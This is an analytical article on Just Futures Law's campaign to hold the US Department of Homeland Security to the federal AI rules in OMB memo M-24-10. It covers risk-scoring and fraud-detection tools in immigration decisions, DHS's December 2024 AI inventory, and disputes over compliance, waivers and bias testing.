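# Just Futures Law and the Federal Rules on AI at the Department of Homeland Security

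## Just Futures Law and the federal AI rules it invoked

Just Futures Law (JFL) is an immigrant-rights legal organisation in the United States. Since 2023 it has tried to use the federal government's own rules on artificial intelligence (AI) to stop, or at least expose, the use of AI tools in immigration decisions at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The most important of those rules was a March 2024 memo, M-24-10, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues binding policy to federal agencies. The memo gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply a set of safeguards to any AI that affects people's rights, or stop using it. JFL organised its campaign around that date. OMB replaced the memo in April 2025, under President Trump.

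### The organisation and the three agencies

Four women who had worked at the National Immigration Project of the National Lawyers Guild founded JFL in 2019. One of them, the lawyer Paromita Shah, is its executive director. Justice Power's *Just Futures Law* describes it as an abolitionist organisation that works to dismantle mass surveillance, incarceration and deportation and looks critically at proposals to reform them. That stance is in tension with a campaign based on compliance rules, because such rules let an agency keep any tool that meets them.

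Before JFL worked on AI, it mainly used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. In October 2019 JFL and the UCI Immigrant Rights Clinic (2019), a law-school clinic in California, asked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for records on Palantir, the data company that builds and maintains some of ICE's information systems. The request led to a court case in 2020. Lawyers at EFF, the digital-rights group, then represented JFL and three other organisations in a suit for records on data collection during the COVID-19 pandemic, including records on a Palantir platform at the health department. One co-plaintiff was Mijente, a Latino organising group that has regularly partnered with JFL.

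In August 2021 JFL sued ICE again, over its purchases from commercial data brokers. Just Futures Law's *JFL v ICE (Data Broker FOIA)* lists contracts and work plans among the records released. It also lists a report in The Intercept that ICE had searched a LexisNexis database more than a million times in seven months. JFL and its partners also used such records to write reports. Public Citizen, which represented Mijente in an earlier suit over a planned mass-arrest operation, says the records from that case were a key component of a report by Mijente, JFL and Detention Watch Network.

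Three agencies inside DHS make most of the decisions at issue. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for work permits, green cards, asylum and citizenship. *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the report JFL wrote with Mijente, put its caseload at 8 million applications a year, including 875,000 for naturalisation. ICE arrests, detains and deports people inside the country, and sets the terms of electronic monitoring for people after release. Nearly 200,000 people were in its monitoring programme when the report came out. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the border and decides whom to admit or hold there. A finding by one agency can also harm a person beyond that agency's own decision. If USCIS labels an applicant a fraud risk, the person may lose the application, then other forms of relief, and eventually face deportation.

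### From inventories to a deadline

The federal rules accumulated over four years, starting in the first Trump administration. In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set out principles for agency AI, including that it be accurate, reliable and lawful, and required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. When the second Trump administration was reviewing Biden's AI policies, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) reminded OMB that Trump had started the inventories.

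In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress told OMB to write guidance for agencies, with public input, on matters that included bias and unintended consequences. OMB had still not done so two years later, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025). (Sorelle Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working at the White House.) Congress therefore repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022. That act also made the inventory a legal requirement for agencies, including DHS but not the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. A later president could rewrite the instructions for the inventory but could not abolish it by memo.

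The 2022 act also required DHS to adopt policies on AI and civil rights, and DHS issued one in August 2023. In the passage that Mao and colleagues quote, the department pledged not to use AI to "improperly profile, target or to discriminate against any individual", or for "improper systemic, indiscriminate, or large-scale monitoring". JFL considered this strong language on civil rights. It is strong, but its limits depend heavily on the words "improperly" and "improper", and DHS is the first to decide what they mean.

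President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed OMB to set minimum risk-management practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and it required every agency to have a Chief AI Officer. OMB published a draft memo two days later and the final one, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Friedler and Selbst call memos of this type "intermediate instruments", specific enough for an agency to act on but general enough to cover both a veterans' suicide-risk model and a search for invasive bullfrogs. M-24-10 mattered to JFL because it required agencies to stop using tools that didn't meet the minimum practices, whereas the earlier texts had asked agencies to disclose their tools and honour principles.

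### How M-24-10 works

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memo from OMB's director, applies to AI that agencies develop, use or procure, including contractors' products. No system is too simple to qualify as AI, but the definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would therefore cover a statistical model fitted to past cases but not a points table that officials drew up by hand. The memo does not mention citizenship. One commenter on the draft had asked OMB to protect everyone in the country regardless of immigration status. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its published answer to the comments, that it had deliberately not defined the memo's scope by who is affected. Noncitizens are therefore covered by default.

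**Classification.** The strictest safeguards attach to "rights-impacting" AI. This means AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or entity, where the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important services. To spare agencies from arguing every case from scratch, OMB attached a list of uses that it presumes to be rights-impacting. Immigration has its own entry, which covers:

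- deciding, or providing risk assessments about, immigration, asylum or detention status;
- risk assessments of people who intend to travel to the country or have already entered it;
- the use of biometrics or social-media monitoring to determine access to the border or to immigration services;
- tracking people's physical location for immigration and detention purposes;
- forecasting migration.

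That list covers most of what ICE, CBP and USCIS might do to an individual with a predictive tool, but the presumption is rebuttable. A use falls under the presumption if it controls or "significantly influence[s]" one of the listed decisions. It stays under the safeguards only if it also meets the definition, which requires the tool's output to be a "principal basis" for the decision. If an ICE officer reads a risk score along with the file and an interview, the score may well influence the outcome significantly, yet the Chief AI Officer could conclude that the officer's own judgement was the basis for the decision. However, OMB wrote "a" principal basis and not "the", so a score can qualify alongside other grounds. Much therefore depends on how the Chief AI Officer interprets the definition, and this is an agency official whose job under the same memo includes promoting AI as well as managing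 its risks. At DHS in 2024 the post was held by Eric Hysen, who was also Chief Information Officer.

The minimum practices require an agency to complete an impact assessment before using a rights-impacting tool. The assessment must cover the tool's purpose, its likely benefits and risks, and the quality of its data. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency should not use the tool. The agency must also test the tool in realistic conditions. An office that did not help develop the tool must review the results, though it may belong to the same agency. The agency must check whether the tool performs worse for some demographic groups or relies on stand-ins for race or another protected trait, and consult the affected communities. Once the tool is running, the agency must monitor it, review it at least yearly, and train the staff who act on its output.

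The memo requires agencies to document their impact assessments and be ready to report them to OMB, but not to publish them. The public gets a plain-language entry in the inventory, subject to the usual protections for sensitive law-enforcement information.

Three further practices concern the individual directly, and JFL leaned on them heavily:

- *Notice.* An agency must tell people when its use of AI results in an adverse decision about them, and how to contact the agency. In an active law-enforcement investigation the notice may come later.
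- *Redress.* People must be able to contest the result before a human being, where practicable. An agency that already has an appeals process can use that one.
- *Opt-out.* People must be able to choose a human alternative, again where practicable. No opt-out is necessary if the AI serves solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation.

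Under the fraud exception, USCIS could run a tool used only to detect fraudulent applications without offering an opt-out. It would still have to give notice, because OMB's examples of an adverse decision include "deeming a transaction fraudulent".

An agency that had not put the practices in place by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the tool until it complied. However, there were three lawful ways to keep using a listed tool without all of the practices in place.

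| Route | Who decides | Ground | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination that the use is not rights-impacting | Chief AI Officer | A documented risk assessment of the system in its context | No expiry; report to OMB within 30 days; yearly certification and public summary |
| Waiver of one or more practices | Chief AI Officer | Compliance would raise overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | No expiry; report to OMB within 30 days; yearly certification and public summary |
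| Extension of the deadline | OMB, at the agency's request | The use cannot feasibly comply in time | One year at most, with no renewal; request due before 15 October 2024 |

Mao and colleagues write that the Chief AI Officer approves both extensions and waivers. They are wrong about extensions. The officer only submits the request, and OMB decides whether to grant it, as DHS correctly says. A group trying to hold DHS to the date could therefore not rely on Hysen to turn down an extension, though he could refuse a waiver. The memo's wording may explain the mistake. One sentence allows an agency to "request an extension or grant a waiver to this requirement through its CAIO", which can be misread as giving the officer both powers. A cross-reference elsewhere in the memo also gives the wrong paragraph for waivers, citing the one on extensions instead.

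The memo does not cover AI that is part of a "National Security System". Federal statute defines these, roughly, as systems that serve intelligence, military command or weapons, or that handle classified information. Several commenters had warned that an agency might stretch the term to exempt immigration and policing tools that served national security only marginally. OMB answered that Biden's order required the exclusion, and that agencies could not apply the label lightly because statute limits the grounds for it. When M-24-10 came out, Cody Venzke of the ACLU objected that harmful uses by national security agencies remained "largely unchecked". *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) describes the presidential memorandum that set separate rules for these systems in October 2024.

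Intelligence agencies are exempt from all the minimum practices, but ICE, CBP and USCIS are not intelligence agencies. The memo has no general exemption for law enforcement, although JFL's report mentions "loopholes" for it. OMB put many police uses on the presumed list, from facial recognition to licence-plate readers. Law enforcement does get some leeway from qualifications to particular practices, such as delayed notice, and from the Chief AI Officer's power to waive practices for the sake of "critical agency operations". JFL's report singles out the risk of such waivers, and its reading of the memo is correct on that point.

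A footnote in M-24-10 states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so neither JFL nor an applicant harmed by a non-compliant tool could sue on the basis of the memo alone. Some commenters had wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in advance. Outsiders had to rely on persuasion, the published inventory, and records they could force agencies to release under FOIA, which does give them a right to sue.

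### The comments of December 2023

Before JFL tried to enforce these rules, it led comments on the draft on behalf of 35 civil-rights, immigrant-rights and racial-justice groups. OMB took comments until 5 December 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) and received 208 written submissions. *Reining in AI Surveillance*, JFL's summary of its work on the subject, reports that the groups' comments addressed flaws in the draft's framework for assessing risk and made nine additional recommendations, but it does not list those recommendations. OMB's response sorts the submissions by topic and names none of the commenters, so it does not show whether JFL's groups won any particular change.

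Critics of the waiver power proposed time limits, periodic reviews, publication or outright abolition. OMB kept the power without a time limit but added a yearly certification and public summaries. After many commenters called the compliance date of 1 August 2024 too aggressive for agencies, OMB moved it to 1 December, which gave DHS four more months.

Some commenters had asked OMB to ban certain uses of AI outright, including predictive risk systems in immigration. OMB refused to add any bans, saying that the memo already directed agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not outweigh its risks. DHS would make the initial judgment about whether an immigration risk score passed that test.

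## The 2024 report and the letters demanding a halt

In June 2024, about three months after OMB issued M-24-10, JFL and Mijente published *Automating Deportation*, a survey of the DHS tools that the memo would govern. Earlier research had dealt mostly with surveillance by ICE and CBP, but *Automating Deportation* concentrated on AI in decisions about individual cases, particularly at USCIS. JFL spent the rest of the year trying to get people with authority over those tools to act on the report.

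### What the report drew on

Mao and colleagues relied mainly on government documents. DHS's AI inventory briefly described each listed tool. Privacy impact assessments, which agencies publish to explain how a system handles personal data, covered some of the older systems in more detail. JFL, Mijente and Community Justice Exchange had obtained internal records on electronic monitoring by suing ICE under FOIA. The researchers filled gaps with contracts, press reports and academic studies.

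The researchers did not have the algorithms, the training data, error rates, or any figures on how often officers followed a tool's output. In most cases, they could show that a tool existed and what DHS said it was for, but not how well it worked or whether it had changed anyone's case. The report's detailed passages and endnotes make these limits fairly clear, with words such as "appears", "seemingly" and "likely". Its headings make stronger claims. One says USCIS uses AI "to make decisions" on naturalisation and asylum, while the text beneath it describes tools that recommend or flag.

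### Predictions and plagiarism checks at USCIS

Predicted to Naturalize is a machine-learning tool, which finds patterns in data instead of following only hand-written rules. According to Mao and colleagues, it screens citizenship applications and predicts whether the applicant is eligible. USCIS had published nothing on how it does this. The legal test for eligibility is complicated. For example, an applicant must have been continuously present in the country for long enough and must have "good moral character", which certain conduct rules out. Mao and colleagues feared that the tool would get such questions wrong or repeat the agency's past discrimination.

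The report cites good evidence of past discrimination. Emily Ryo and Reed Humphrey had studied USCIS decisions from 2014 to 2018 and found that the agency was less likely to grant citizenship to Black, Latino and Muslim applicants, after controlling for other factors. A model trained on those decisions could well learn the same pattern. But USCIS had not disclosed what data it used to train the tool, so the report's concern about bias in the tool is an inference from bias among the officers. A second tool, I-539 Approval Prediction, which was still in development, would predict whether USCIS should approve an application to extend a visa.

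Asylum Text Analytics scans the part of an asylum application where people describe in their own words what they fled. According to DHS's inventory, it looks for "common language patterns" to "identify plagiarism-based fraud". It also covers applications for withholding of removal, a related protection against deportation to a country where the person would face persecution. Repeated text may indicate that a dishonest preparer sold one invented story to many clients, but honest applications may also share wording, for instance because the same translator or legal clinic helped with them. Mao and colleagues cite Jeremy Rud, who had asked whether boilerplate language amounts to plagiarism. USCIS had not explained how it distinguished between them.

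The report's other argument about this tool is weaker. It cites research showing that cheating-detection software wrongly flags the work of non-native English speakers. The main study it cites, by Weixin Liang and colleagues, tested programs that try to detect text written by a chatbot. Asylum Text Analytics instead compares applications with one another, so the study is a reason to test for language bias but not direct evidence that the tool is biased.

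DHS had publicly listed the tool since 2022, according to Refugees International's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information*. Refugees International requested records about the tool in December 2022 and, still without an answer, went to court two years later. DHS shut the tool down by the end of 2024, according to JFL's later analysis in Tech Policy Press, *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory*.

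USCIS also planned to add predictive modelling to FDNS-DS NextGen, the case-management system of its fraud and national-security directorate. The system helps officers screen many kinds of application for "fraud, public safety, or national security concerns". Mao and colleagues could not establish whether the AI was already in use. One DHS publication put the system at the "initiation" stage and another at "operation and maintenance". This mattered because a fraud finding can bar some people from the United States for life, and immigration fraud is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. USCIS may also share such findings with other agencies. In a January 2021 privacy assessment of a similar text-screening program at USCIS, DHS stated that ICE could use it for "investigatory and immigration court functions".

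### ICE's two scores

The report's main discovery was the Hurricane Score. The evidence came from the FOIA records, since DHS had left the tool out of its inventory. ICE and its contractor BI Inc. appear to run this algorithm weekly to estimate how likely each person in the monitoring programme is to "abscond", or stop complying. BI's case-management software displays the score, and ICE receives an automatic alert when it changes.

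According to a chart in the records, ICE gives its top rating, 5, or "very likely to abscond", when the algorithm puts the probability of absconding above 42%. Mao and colleagues observe in an endnote that ICE can therefore give the worst rating to a person who, by the algorithm's own estimate, is more likely to comply than to abscond. This does not show that the score is inaccurate. Any cut-off trades false alarms against missed cases, and 42% may be far above the average for the programme. But "very likely" is a misleading label for a 42% probability, and an officer who saw only the label would overestimate the risk.

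The records contained less information about how ICE used the score. Mao and colleagues wrote that ICE "likely" used it to justify stricter monitoring and "could" be using it to keep people under intensive surveillance or detain them again. After conversations with ICE, researchers and advocates, they also suspected that the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) fed into the score, but said they could not confirm this.

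The RCA is older and much better documented. ICE has used it since 2012 to assess whether an arrested immigrant is a danger to the community or likely to flee, and to recommend whether to detain the person. The 2012 privacy assessment lists the tool's inputs, including criminal and immigration history, substance abuse, disability, family members at home, time at the current address, property, work and education. ICE has never revealed how the tool combines them.

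At first the RCA could recommend release. Mao and colleagues report that ICE changed the tool in 2015 and 2017 so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. Civil-rights groups sued in 2020, arguing that ICE had "rigged" the tool and violated the constitutional right to due process.

This episode is the report's clearest case of an agency changing a tool to produce the outcomes it wanted. The concern does not depend on guesses about training data or on the RCA being AI, which DHS denies. But M-24-10 applies only to AI, so the best evidence of abuse concerned a tool that the memo might not cover. The report calls the RCA and the Hurricane Score "seemingly AI-powered".

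### Six alleged violations

Mao and colleagues accused DHS of six "key violations of existing AI policy and law". Most of the accusations were based on M-24-10, whose deadline was still more than five months away.

| Allegation in June 2024 | Position under the federal rules at that time |
|---|---|
| DHS had published no AI impact assessments, and its inventory was incomplete and sometimes inaccurate | Assessments due by 1 December, with no duty to publish them; the inventory was already a legal duty |
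| No evidence that DHS monitored its tools for errors or civil-rights violations | Monitoring due by 1 December |
| No process for telling people about adverse AI decisions or correcting them | Due by 1 December; an existing appeals process could serve for redress |
| No way to know whether DHS was exempting tools from the rules | DHS needed no waiver before 1 December |
| No consultation with affected communities | Due by 1 December |
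| No way to opt out | Due by 1 December where practicable; not required for tools used solely to detect fraud |

Five of the six thus concerned work that DHS had not shown it had done and still had time to do. The report objects in its main text that applicants could not opt out of USCIS's tools, but several of those tools look for fraud, and the report acknowledges in an endnote that the opt-out rule does not cover fraud investigations.

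JFL could also know more about some failings than others. An agency may assess a tool's impact or test it for bias without publishing anything, so a lack of public evidence proves little. But notices and opt-outs are useful only if they reach applicants and their lawyers, so if immigration lawyers had never seen one, that was decent evidence that none existed. JFL could also fairly reply that DHS, which held all the information, should have to show that its tools were safe.

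The complaint about the inventory had a stronger legal basis, because agencies had been required to publish one since before M-24-10. DHS had listed neither the Hurricane Score nor the RCA. JFL said that over months of checking the department's AI website, its researchers saw programs appear, change and disappear without explanation. Some USCIS programs disappeared in November 2023. When a JFL researcher asked the Chief Information Officer's office why, the office restored them without further explanation.

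Mao and colleagues support this by citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which did find the inventory inaccurate. Reason's *Be Wary of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Ambitions* quotes the GAO's finding that DHS, by its own acknowledgment, "does not confirm whether uses are correctly characterized as AI". This supports JFL's view that the list was unreliable, but it does not show that DHS was leaving tools out.

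The report also has an appendix on border towers, facial recognition, data brokers and other systems. It says that none of them complied with the rules, though it could not confirm that the robot dogs DHS had tested at the border used AI.

### The September letter

JFL next sought allies for an open letter to Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, titled *Cancel DHS Use of AI Technologies for Immigration Enforcement and Adjudication*. The copy posted by The Advocates for Human Rights (2024) is dated 4 September. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 142 signers. The figure of 140 that sometimes appears comes from descriptions such as EFF's, which lists EFF, JFL "and 140 other groups". The signers ranged from Detention Watch Network and the AI Now Institute to the American Jewish Committee, Bread for the World and the Service Employees International Union.

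The letter demanded less than the report. The report's first recommendation called for suspending "any" AI used in immigration enforcement or adjudication, then added that DHS could avoid this by fixing its violations. The letter called for suspending only tools that did not comply by 1 December. It also said that DHS's use of AI "appears to violate" federal policy, whereas the report had stated outright that it did. An organisation could sign the letter without opposing immigration enforcement or AI as such, which may help explain why so many signed. An endnote asked Mayorkas and Eric Hysen, the Chief AI Officer, not to issue waivers for tools behind critical immigration decisions. This request deserved more prominence, because a waiver would let DHS formally meet the deadline and keep the tool.

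The groups overstated one point when they wrote that CBP's surveillance towers contradicted DHS's promise not to use AI for "surveillance, or tracking of individuals". The promise in DHS's 2023 policy covers only "improper" tracking, a limit the letter left out.

### The Pangea suit

JFL sued for records on 3 October 2024 without waiting for a reply. It filed the case in the federal district court in Washington with Mijente and Pangea Legal Services, another immigration nonprofit. (JFL's summary gives the date as 4 October.) Law360's *Pangea Legal Services et al v. USCIS et al* (2024) lists USCIS, ICE and DHS as the agencies involved.

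The groups had already filed several FOIA requests about AI in DHS's operations. *Immigrant Groups Sue DHS for Artificial Intelligence Disclosures* (Kreighbaum, 2024) reported that they asked the court to make DHS speed up its search and release the records. DHS had published a plan for complying with M-24-10 in September, but the plaintiffs argued that the public still lacked crucial information on how officers used the tools and what safeguards applied. They also repeated the report's claim that DHS was not notifying people or giving them a way to challenge AI decisions.

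In June, JFL and Mijente had written that DHS officials "use AI to make a range of decisions". The complaint has nearly the same sentence, but with "to inform" in place of "to make". The new wording is easier to defend and close to what DHS would soon say itself.

The suit could force DHS to release documents but not to stop using a tool. Just Futures Law lists the suit among its legal efforts but reports no ruling, settlement or released records, so the suit's current status is uncertain.

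### Hysen's answer

Hysen replied to JFL in October. JFL had contacted him earlier in the year to question the fairness of scoring people as flight risks and to raise concerns about the data that ICE's monitoring app, SmartLINK, collects. *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024) describes the reply, which the Associated Press (AP) obtained.

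Hysen confirmed that the Hurricane Score exists and runs from 1 to 5. It estimates the risk that an immigrant with a pending case will fail to check in with ICE. Its inputs include the person's number of violations, time in the programme and whether they have a travel document. JFL had known none of these inputs in June, so its pressure had produced new information. But these three examples fall well short of describing the model, since the AP's account of the letter contains no weights, training data or accuracy figures and leaves unclear whether the RCA feeds into the score.

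Hysen wrote that the Hurricane Score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance" and that ICE officers consider it along with other information. A DHS spokesperson similarly told the AP that the department does not use AI outputs "as the sole basis for any law enforcement action or denial of benefits". DHS also said it was committed to transparency, privacy and civil rights, and was working to implement the Biden administration's requirements.

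These answers correct JFL's looser claims that AI "makes" decisions, but they do not exempt the Hurricane Score from M-24-10, because a score can be "a principal basis" for a decision without being the only one. Whether an officer's review offers much protection in practice is a separate dispute.

Paromita Shah, JFL's director, told the AP that people scored as flight risks are more likely to stay in detention, where it is harder to prepare a defence. That is plausible for any flight-risk score, but the Hurricane Score rates people whom ICE has already released into monitoring, so its more direct effects would be tighter monitoring or a return to detention. ICE has used data from the programme to make arrests before. Parvini and colleagues report that in 2018, BI employees in Virginia passed immigrants' GPS locations to federal authorities, who arrested more than 40 people.

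Hysen also told JFL that officials might waive the federal requirements for certain uses. The September signers had asked him for the opposite.

### The appeal to OMB

On 22 November JFL and its allies bypassed DHS and wrote to OMB. The letter had 106 signers, by JFL's count. According to EPIC (2024), a privacy-rights group that signed, they called on OMB to require DHS to end its non-compliant systems, to refuse extra time for those that were "fundamentally non-compliant", and to hold DHS to its own AI framework as well as the federal one.

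It made sense to ask OMB, since only OMB could grant extensions and it had by then received any request from DHS. According to JFL's summary, the groups also asked OMB to deny waivers, but Hysen was the official who could grant those.

Donald Trump had won the presidential election after promising mass deportation and vowing to repeal Biden's AI policy. OMB had about two months left to enforce the memo against DHS before he took office. EPIC warned that the non-compliant systems could be used for mass detention and deportation. The GEO Group, the private-prison company that owns BI, told investors that month that it could expand monitoring from 182,500 people to "several hundreds of thousands, or even millions".

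An OMB spokesperson told the AP that agencies had to bring their tools into compliance by 1 December and that OMB would publicly disclose any extensions or waivers that month, but OMB did not promise to refuse them.

### Questions from Congress

After the deadline passed, thirteen House Democrats wrote to Mayorkas on 19 December, with copies to Hysen and OMB's director. Raúl Grijalva of Arizona was the first signer. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024), cites *Automating Deportation* and borrows heavily from it. One question, on whether USCIS could manipulate an algorithm to discourage immigration from particular countries, appears word for word in the report. The members also asked why programs had disappeared from the inventory and then reappeared.

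Their demands were inconsistent. They first asked DHS to suspend AI "until proper guidelines are set in place", although OMB had issued guidelines in March and the complaint was that DHS had not followed them. Later they wrote that the use of AI "must completely end" until people could opt out and DHS had continuous safeguards against bias. This second demand was stricter than M-24-10, which allowed exceptions to the opt-out.

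Some of the members' own questions were better, such as how often immigration officers reject or depart from a tool's recommendation. The answer would have helped to test DHS's defence that people make the decisions. If officers almost never departed from the Hurricane Score, it would be hard to describe the score as merely informative. But a high rate of agreement could also mean that the score was accurate, so the figure would need to come with error rates. The members also asked how long DHS keeps the data, who it shares them with, and whether it would tell the public when it shut down a tool for failing the federal criteria.

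A letter from individual members cannot compel an agency to answer. They gave Mayorkas, who had a month left in office, until 30 December.

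## DHS's December 2024 inventory and the dispute over compliance

DHS published its new AI inventory on 16 December 2024, fifteen days after the M-24-10 deadline. Eric Hysen, the Chief AI Officer, explained it in a statement the same day. *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024) reports 158 active uses of AI, compared with 67 entries in total in the 2023 inventory.

Much of that increase came from fuller disclosure, so it does not measure how fast DHS was adopting AI. OMB had asked agencies to list more uses and give more information about each, and DHS went from 17 data fields per entry to 54. DHS also reviewed sensitive uses it had previously withheld and decided it could disclose something about every use that M-24-10 covered. It still left out AI in its intelligence offices and national security systems, along with ordinary commercial software.

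### DHS's case for compliance

Hysen classified 39 of the uses as affecting people's rights, their safety or both. DHS had already deployed 29 of these, and by his count 24 met all the minimum practices. OMB had granted extensions for the other five. JFL and its allies had asked Hysen in September not to issue waivers, and he had issued none, writing only that they had proved unnecessary.

Officials in each agency made the initial classifications with their lawyers and technical experts. The department's information, privacy and civil-rights offices then reviewed them. Hysen, who headed the information office as Chief Information Officer, made the final decision. Fourteen of the 24 compliant tools used face recognition or face capture, and DHS had already approved them under its own 2023 directive. The other ten went through a new department-wide review.

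The inventory's front page, DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), has slightly different figures.

| | Front page | Hysen's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting uses | 40 | 39 |
| Deployed | 28 | 29 |
| Not yet deployed | 12 | 10 |
| Deployed and compliant | 23 | 24 |
| Deployed with an extension | 5 | 5 |
| Presumed to be covered, then ruled out | 24 | 27 |

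Most of the differences exist because the front page's figures are as of 1 December. Hysen explained that DHS had since retired one deployed use and identified another. DHS did not explain why the number of uses ruled out differs.

The front page also asserts that DHS was "in full compliance" with the minimum practices. That is true only if tools with extensions count as compliant. The extensions were lawful, but they meant that DHS was using five tools without all the safeguards:

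- CBP Translate, which officers use for informal conversations but not for formal interviews;
- Babel and Fivecast ONYX, with which CBP searches social media and other public sources for information about people;
- the Passive Body Scanner, which looks for concealed objects on pedestrians at CBP facilities;
- the Video Analysis Tool, with which ICE's investigative branch extracts faces from video to compare with government databases.

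JFL and its allies had asked OMB in November to refuse extra time to "fundamentally non-compliant" systems. Hysen wrote that DHS needed the time to get information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. CBP and ICE had been using all five tools without this basic information. The extensions ran to 1 December 2025, though Hysen expected to finish much sooner. He added that CBP would drop Fivecast ONYX during 2025 for budgetary reasons, so CBP might never have to bring it into compliance.

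Just Security's January 2025 analysis, *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, praised the inventory's size but criticised it for not explaining why each of the five tools needed an extension. Hysen wrote that CBP uses Babel to investigate people whom officers have already singled out by other means, but according to Just Security, the inventory lists it as helping to identify travellers for additional screening. If that is right, Babel can influence whom officers suspect in the first place.

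### The Hurricane Score and its bias test

The Hurricane Score went through the whole M-24-10 procedure. OMB had listed risk assessments about immigration or detention status as presumed to be rights-impacting. Hysen then applied the definition and found that the score met it, because the score was "one (of many) factors" that informed officers' decisions. ICE therefore had to apply the minimum practices by 1 December or shut the tool down.

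DHS's review of the Hurricane Score covered the tool's purpose, risks, data, test results and user training. It found that the algorithm "was not being sufficiently tested for bias in the output". For this tool at least, the finding supports one of JFL's main complaints from June, that there was no evidence DHS was monitoring its tools for civil-rights problems.

Hysen's team then worked with ICE on a new test, comparing people's scores with what had happened to them to see whether accuracy varied "meaningfully" by age, gender or nation of origin. Hysen reported that the score showed no demographic bias and that ICE would keep testing it. On that basis, he declared the score compliant with all of M-24-10.

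He published the result of the test but not the data. His statement does not give the number of people tested, the error rates for any group, or how large a difference would have counted as meaningful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

The choice of measure also matters, because a score can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them very differently. Suppose it is right about 80 of 100 people from each of two countries. It might wrongly rate the other 20 from the first country as likely to abscond and the other 20 from the second as unlikely to. Only people from the first country would then risk stricter monitoring because of a mistake. ICE may have checked for this, but Hysen mentioned only accuracy.

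He did not list race among the traits tested, although M-24-10 directed agencies to look for proxies for race. Nation of origin partly overlaps with race, but testing for it would not reveal a difference between racial groups from one country. Also, if ICE watches some groups more closely, it may record more violations among them, and the number of violations is one of the score's inputs. A test against ICE's own records could miss that bias.

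Besides demographic bias, the inventory listed the risks that the tool might give high scores to people who were unlikely to abscond, or might have learned from unrepresentative data. Just Security found that ICE's entry said only that the agency dealt with such risks "through error analysis during model testing and model performance monitoring". The entry did not report the results. The January 2026 inventory also gave little detail about how enforcement tools performed, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

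### The towers and other uses that DHS ruled out

CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Towers, which use sensors along the border to detect people, animals and vehicles, got the opposite ruling. OMB presumed that tracking people's physical location for law enforcement was rights-impacting, so the towers began under the same presumption as the Hurricane Score. But Hysen concluded that the AI was not "a principal basis" for any decision affecting rights, because it distinguished humans from objects of similar shape and CBP agents reviewed every alert before deciding what to do.

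He also said he would change his mind if an AI predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if alerts sent agents out automatically. This distinction is reasonable, because telling a person from a cow is a much narrower task than judging what the person is likely to do. But Just Security objected that the towers exist to start a chain of events in which agents find, stop and detain people. On this view, DHS was wrong to separate the AI from the operation it serves.

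Hysen ordered CBP to apply the minimum practices to the towers anyway because of "significant public interest" in them. The deadline was 1 February 2025, twelve days after President Trump took office.

Some of the 27 exclusions are easy to defend. One USCIS tool warns people applying for work permits if their photo is too poor to print on a card. The applicant can ignore the warning, which does not affect the decision on the permit. OMB's list covered the tool only because it uses biometrics in an immigration service.

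Other classifications are harder to reconcile. DHS classed CBP Translate as rights- or safety-impacting even though officers are not supposed to use it in formal interviews. Yet it did not give that label to a translation tool that ICE was developing, apparently in part because ICE would not use it "alone" for material vital to a person's rights. A bad translation could do the same damage at either agency. Just Security pointed out that ICE staff might well use the tool to explain rights or deadlines to migrants, who could lose a right by missing a deadline.

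### Why DHS says the RCA is not AI

Hysen also explained why the Risk Classification Assessment was missing from the inventory. Before ICE had the RCA, its staff assessed detained people on paper forms. According to Hysen, the software automates ICE's existing rules and does not learn from data. M-24-10 excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so he concluded that the RCA was not AI.

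If his description of the software is right, this follows directly from the memo. ICE has not published the rules, so outsiders cannot confirm his description, but it is consistent with what they know of the RCA's history. ICE removed the option of release, a change officials can easily make to a set of written rules. JFL's strongest evidence that ICE manipulated the RCA is thus compatible with DHS's view that the RCA is not AI.

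It is still odd that only the Hurricane Score had to pass a bias test under M-24-10, since by Hysen's account the RCA recommends custody decisions and the Hurricane Score "does not itself make or suggest decisions". Hysen wrote that the RCA remained subject to DHS's ordinary technology and privacy oversight, but the same oversight was already in place when ICE stopped the tool from recommending release.

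### JFL's five findings

JFL replied in April 2025, when Paromita Shah published five findings about the inventory in Tech Policy Press. She concluded overall that publishing the inventory was the only Biden administration requirement DHS had met. This is too sweeping, since DHS had also appointed a Chief AI Officer, set up a governance board and carried out the Hurricane Score test. The individual findings vary in quality.

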